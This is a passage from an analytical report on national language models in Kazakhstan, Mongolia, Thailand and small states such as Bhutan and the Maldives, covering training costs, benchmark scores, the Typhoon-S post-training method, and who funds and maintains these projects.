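The institute adapted the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 by training them on over 150 billion tokens of Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish. Some of the Kazakh was translated from English. Beeline, a mobile phone company, lent eight servers with eight H100 chips each. Beeline's software arm, QazCode, had already published a small Kazakh model, and the team concluded from its 3,000 downloads that others needed a Kazakh model too, according to GSMA's *Bridging the Language Gap*.

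If each model was trained on the whole collection once, training both took about 7 × 10²² operations, 30 times as many as EstLLM and a fifth as many as Tilde's model. That much computing would cost $140,000–240,000 at the rental prices used for the European models. The loan may have been worth more, since the team also needed time for experiments. Training began on 23 July 2024, and the institute released the models on 10 December. Renting 64 H100s for those 140 days would cost about $430,000.

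It is less clear who paid the staff. ISSAI thanks a university foundation, QazCode and the national technology park, Astana Hub, and says the project used no taxpayers' money. But *Algorithms Born of Science*, from KazNU, another university that worked on KazLLM, says the project had state support. Both statements could be true if they describe different teams or stages.

Astana Hub later published test scores for KazLLM and its own, much larger model, AlemLLM. Each score is an average over six tests, out of 100.

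| Model | Kazakh | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 63.9 | 75.2 | 84.1 |
| KazLLM, 70 billion | 76.6 | 74.8 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 80.8 | 86.2 |
| Yi-Lightning | 81.2 | 83.4 | 90.9 |
| AlemLLM, 247 billion | 82.6 | 84.8 | 92.1 |

KazLLM gained almost 13 points in Kazakh without getting noticeably worse at Russian or English, and came within a point of GPT-4o. But all six tests were translated from English, partly by machine. KazLLM's biggest gain, 27 points, was on HellaSwag, whose Icelandic translation was the worst that linguists checked. A model trained partly on translated English may also be unusually good at tests translated from English.

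AlemLLM, which Kazakhstan presented in July 2025, had technical support from 01.AI, the Chinese company that makes Yi-Lightning. El.kz's *Kazakhstan unveils Kazakh-language AI model* (2025) links AlemLLM to a platform with nearly the same name as Yi-Lightning, so it is probably an adapted version of that model. AlemLLM scored 1.4 points higher than Yi-Lightning in Kazakh, 1.4 higher in Russian and 1.2 higher in English. These scores give little sign that any changes Astana Hub made helped Kazakh in particular.

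El.kz also reported that AlemLLM outperforms ChatGPT and Gemini in Kazakh, but the published table has no Gemini model, and its only OpenAI model is GPT-4o, from 2024. *ChatGPT's Kazakh Language Push Shows Why AI Must Go Beyond English* (Kemelova, 2026) describes a better test, which OpenAI and the Qazaq Tili association wrote in Kazakh from the start. It covers grammar, proverbs and translation, with 500 further questions on Kazakh history and culture. Running KazLLM, AlemLLM and this year's commercial models on it would show how far behind the national models now are.

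The same partnership has collected a Kazakh corpus of 14 billion tokens, including over 10 billion from archives, museums, libraries and other sources that gave permission. Kazakhstan is therefore helping a foreign company while building its own models, much as Estonia is.

### A Kazakh model from nothing for about $70

Tukenov, an independent researcher, trained four models on Kazakh alone. The largest has 587 million parameters, slightly more than the Chinchilla rule recommends for its 9 billion tokens of training text. Eight rented H100s processed 577,000 tokens a second, so one pass over the text took under four and a half hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $70.

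Tukenov's model got 30.3% on multiple-choice questions about Kazakh culture, where guessing would give 25%. With over 7,000 questions, that is a small but real improvement on chance. A Qwen model of similar size that was not specialised for Kazakh got 31.5%. In reading comprehension, Tukenov's model scored 27.0%, too close to 25% to show that it understood the passages.

Tukenov's model scored 25.5% at sorting texts into seven topics, beating several larger multilingual models, which Tukenov considers a clear advantage. But all four of Tukenov's models scored exactly 25.5%, including one with a twelfth as many parameters, so they may have assigned the same topic to almost every text. A model can be trained cheaply from scratch for a language with this much text, but this does not yet produce a useful assistant.

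### Mongolia's company and its bank

Mongolia's best-known model comes from a private company, Egune AI, which launched in 2022. Golomt Bank, one of the country's largest, has invested $3.5 million in the company at a valuation of $38.5 million, according to Egune AI's *News Release Egune Announcement*. If that valuation includes the new money, the bank owns about 9%.

FF News reports that Mongolia has become the eighth country to train a foundation model independently, and that Egune has trained over 2,100 models in just under three years. That is about two a day, so most must be small models or minor variants.

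The amount of text also makes it unlikely that Egune trained a general assistant from scratch on Mongolian alone. Its founder, Badral Sanlig, said the company used 10 million clean sentences, according to Daily Guardian's *Egune AI builds Mongolian AI to fight digital colonization*. If those sentences average 15 words and Mongolian needs as many Llama tokens per word as Estonian, that is about 340 million tokens, a fifth of what Tilde found in Icelandic. By the Chinchilla rule, that much text suits a model of about 17 million parameters. Egune must have used a lot of other text, an existing model or both.

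Egune's way of collecting text is easier to admire. The company digitised Soviet-era books, transcribed old radio recordings and filtered out machine-made text, which it estimates makes up 40% of Mongolian text online. Other countries with small web collections could do the same, and the text they collected would be useful whichever model they chose.

No public test seems to include Egune. *MM-Eval* (2024) compared five models on Mongolian. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.7% on syntax and 80.5% on knowledge, but no model scored above 29.6% on reasoning. Those models are old, but Egune could be tested the same way. According to The Times of Central Asia's *At Almaty Forum, Tech Leaders Make the Case for AI* (2026), a speaker at the forum in October 2026 called Egune one of the world's most advanced language models, but there is no good reason to believe that without scores.

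### Typhoon-S, a method for a university budget

Typhoon-S is better documented than any of these national models. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai, of the Thai company SCB 10X, published the method in January 2026 with its data and code. It covers only post-training, with one half turning a pretrained model into an assistant and the other training a model in a local specialty, in this case Thai law.

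For the assistant, they started from ThaiLLM-8B, a Qwen model that had already had continued pretraining on 64 billion tokens of Thai. The work then had three steps:

1. **Make Thai examples.** The team gathered Thai requests from existing sets and translated real English ones. A large Qwen model answered them under rules that a program could check, such as a limit on length. The team kept 40,000 examples that passed.
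2. **Train on examples.** The model learned from those 40,000, plus 200,000 general English examples and 100,000 of using software tools.
3. **Learn from a teacher.** The model trained on 160,000 of the examples again, with a larger Qwen model as its teacher. A quarter of the time, the smaller model wrote its own answer and the teacher gave its probabilities for each next token.

The last step, called on-policy distillation, corrects the mistakes the smaller model actually makes. At each position in an answer, training reduces this quantity:

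difference = Σ p(teacher) × ln(p(teacher) / p(student))

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives one Thai word a 60% chance and a synonym 40%, while the student gives them 90% and 10%. The difference is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It falls to zero when the two models agree. Ordinary training on examples would treat only one of the two words as right.

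In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding distillation raised the average score on 14 tests from 37.5 to 43.9. The largest gain, from 65.4 to 93.4, was on a test of whether the model could write Thai with English mixed in naturally and no stray characters from other scripts. Leaving the small set of Thai examples out of the second step lowered the average before distillation from 37.5 to 34.4.

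But Qwen's own assistant averaged 48.1, so the cheap method did not match Alibaba's post-training. It came out ahead only when the team started from the Thai model. The finished 8-billion-parameter assistant averaged 71.2 on five Thai tests, against 66.7 for Qwen's. Over half of that lead came from one set of 100 questions that required searching Wikipedia. Across all the English and Thai tests, Typhoon-S was about five points behind Qwen's assistant, based on averages recalculated from the individual scores. The paper gives two different pairs of averages for that comparison.

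The price of under $800 also excludes the Thai pretraining. By the usual formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 billion tokens would cost about $6,000–10,000 in computing. A university could still afford that, but it is around ten times the advertised price.

### Teaching a small model Thai law

The second half of the method may be more useful to a government. The team gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a legal question and two tools, one to search a collection of Thai law and one to read a document. The model could use the tools several times before answering. A small OpenAI model then compared the Qwen model's answer with the correct one and gave a reward.

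The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. It mostly strengthens what the model already knows, so the team also had it predict ordinary legal text in about 60% of the training steps:

total loss = reward loss + 0.1 × text-prediction loss

In the other 40%, they dropped the second term. This took four H100s about a day, or roughly $200 at $2 per GPU-hour, not including fees for the judging model.

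| System | Thai legal questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Trained 4-billion-parameter model, without tools | 19.3% |
| GPT-5, without tools | 28.8% |
| Original 4-billion-parameter model, with tools | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, with similar tools | 75.3% |
| GRPO alone, with tools | 73.7% |
| GRPO and legal text, with tools | 78.0% |

The test has about 300 questions, too few for the trained model's small lead over GPT-5 to be reliable, and the team trained the model for exactly this kind of test. GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model. Still, matching it on a local task for a few hundred dollars is impressive, and training on Thai law barely changed the model's general abilities.

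Countries whose languages have far less text could reuse some of this. The 300,000 English and tool-use examples work for any country, and officials could write a few thousand questions and answers about their country's laws even if the web has almost no text in their language.

The Thai examples and the teacher are harder to replace. Both depended on a large open model that already wrote good Thai. If no such model writes good Dzongkha, Bhutan's national language, distillation would pass the large model's mistakes on to the smaller one. The full version of the method also normally requires the teacher and the student to use the same tokeniser. A team that has changed its tokeniser, as KazLLM's did to fit Kazakh better, could not use a standard teacher without extra work. ThaiLLM's 64 billion tokens are also about seven times what Tukenov found in Kazakh. For a much smaller language, it looks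 better to start with the legal half.

### When the donor or investor leaves

A country can build a model on borrowed servers, but the loan does not provide for maintaining it. ISSAI handed KazLLM to Astana Hub in December 2024 and says nobody asked it to develop the model further. As of February 2026, it did not know whether any public service was using KazLLM. By its count, about five major versions of GPT and seven of Qwen came out in the 13 months after KazLLM's release. The institute later returned to the work as part of a research consortium building a Kazakh model, as Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *ИИ-решения для казахского языка* (2026) describes.

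Kazakhstan no longer lacks processors. Its state supercomputer, Alem.Cloud, has 496 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to National Information Technologies' *National Supercomputer*. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100. If each chip matched the speed Olmo 3's developers got from H100s, Alem.Cloud could repeat both KazLLM training runs in six days. A machine that size would cost about $21 million at the H100 prices in the study of Brazil and Mexico. Kazakhstan has a second supercomputer, Al-Farabium, and officials planned to start another in October 2026, according to Forbes.kz's *Токаеву доложили о запуске нового суперкомпьютера в Казахстане* (2026).

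The main shortage is now in people and upkeep rather than chips. A government can buy a supercomputer in one budget, but it has to pay engineers every year. ISSAI puts Kazakhstan's research spending at about 0.2% of GDP, compared with over 1% in fast-developing middle-income countries. It also suggests that the new machines could run KazLLM for the public if more important services leave enough capacity.

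Mongolia is at an earlier stage. UNDP's *AI and Mongolia* lists too few specialists and too little high-performance computing among the country's main problems. Mongolia's first data centre with H200 chips was ready in July 2026, according to Shuud.mn's *Баянгол дүүрэг “Ухаалаг Баянгол” хөтөлбөрийн хүрээнд хиймэл оюуны (AI) дата төвтэй болно* (2026). *Mongolia Bets on Sovereign AI With Blaize Partnership* (Khulan, 2026) reports that a month later the country announced a partnership on domestic AI computing with Blaize, an American chip company.

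Egune's dependence on a single large investor is riskier in one respect than KazLLM's dependence on a lender. KazLLM's parameters are public, so researchers can keep using them for non-commercial work even if every sponsor leaves, but a private company's investors can sell it, close it or turn it towards more profitable customers. Golomt's $3.5 million would also buy only about 80 H100 chips and the servers that hold them, leaving nothing for salaries. A government that relies on such a company could ask for a copy of the model, with the right to keep using it if the company fails.

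Lu and colleagues advise governments to spread their dependence across several software vendors, chip suppliers and experts. Kazakhstan has done this with models. It built KazLLM on an American model, had Chinese help with AlemLLM, and worked with Presight G42, from the United Arab Emirates, on another project. It has not diversified its chips, since both of its supercomputers use Nvidia's. If Washington stopped new sales, Kazakhstan would have nowhere obvious to get more.

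### Bhutan and the Maldives buy first

Bhutan has under 800,000 people and the Maldives about half a million, and neither is trying to pretrain a model. *South Asia's smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year* (Shareef, 2026) compares what they have done instead. Shareef is a former Maldivian minister of state who led work on the country's digital identity system.

Bhutan's DHI InnoTech is building a national AI platform connected to a shared store of national data. In the first phase, the platform will send requests to foreign companies' models. Moving to processors inside Bhutan depends on funding, and foreign cloud services remain the fallback. Lu and colleagues describe the same order, buying first for speed while training people to build later. If the second phase is never funded, citizens' questions will keep going abroad. Bhutan's prime minister has offered the country's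 clean energy for foreign data centres, and Bhutan could ask for computing time in return.

The Maldives began by deciding which AI projects to work on first. In May 2026, the organisation MINDCo and the Bank of Maldives held a seven-day public vote on 23 possible uses of AI from five institutions. People could vote in Dhivehi, the national language, or in English. Their votes counted for 30% of each score, and an expert jury and a live audience decided the rest. The ranking set the order of work and did not eliminate any project.

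That is a sensible way for a small state to spend a small budget, and it is much cheaper than building a model before anyone has a use for it. But Shareef could not find the final results or any account of which systems had gone into service. An AI bill that the president announced in April was still not on parliament's list by early December.

Shareef wants regional cooperation to give small countries affordable computing on published terms, without dependence on one provider. EuroHPC already does most of this for its members. He also asks whether people who speak Dhivehi or Dzongkha will keep a say in how others use shared data in their languages.

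### Keeping the recordings in Māori hands

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, kept control of its own work. In 2018, it ran a ten-day competition in which volunteers read Māori phrases aloud. It collected about 300 hours of speech and used them to build a speech recogniser. New Zealand's government later supported the work with NZ$13 million over seven years, or roughly €1 million a year. Estonia reportedly spends about the same amount on language resources.

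The broadcaster lets others use its data only under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship, which requires that the use benefit Māori. Iceland and Estonia, by contrast, opened their text to everyone. As in Lithuania, restricting the data may leave foreign products worse at the language. But speakers who gave their voices can still influence how the recordings are used, and the broadcaster can bargain with companies that want them.
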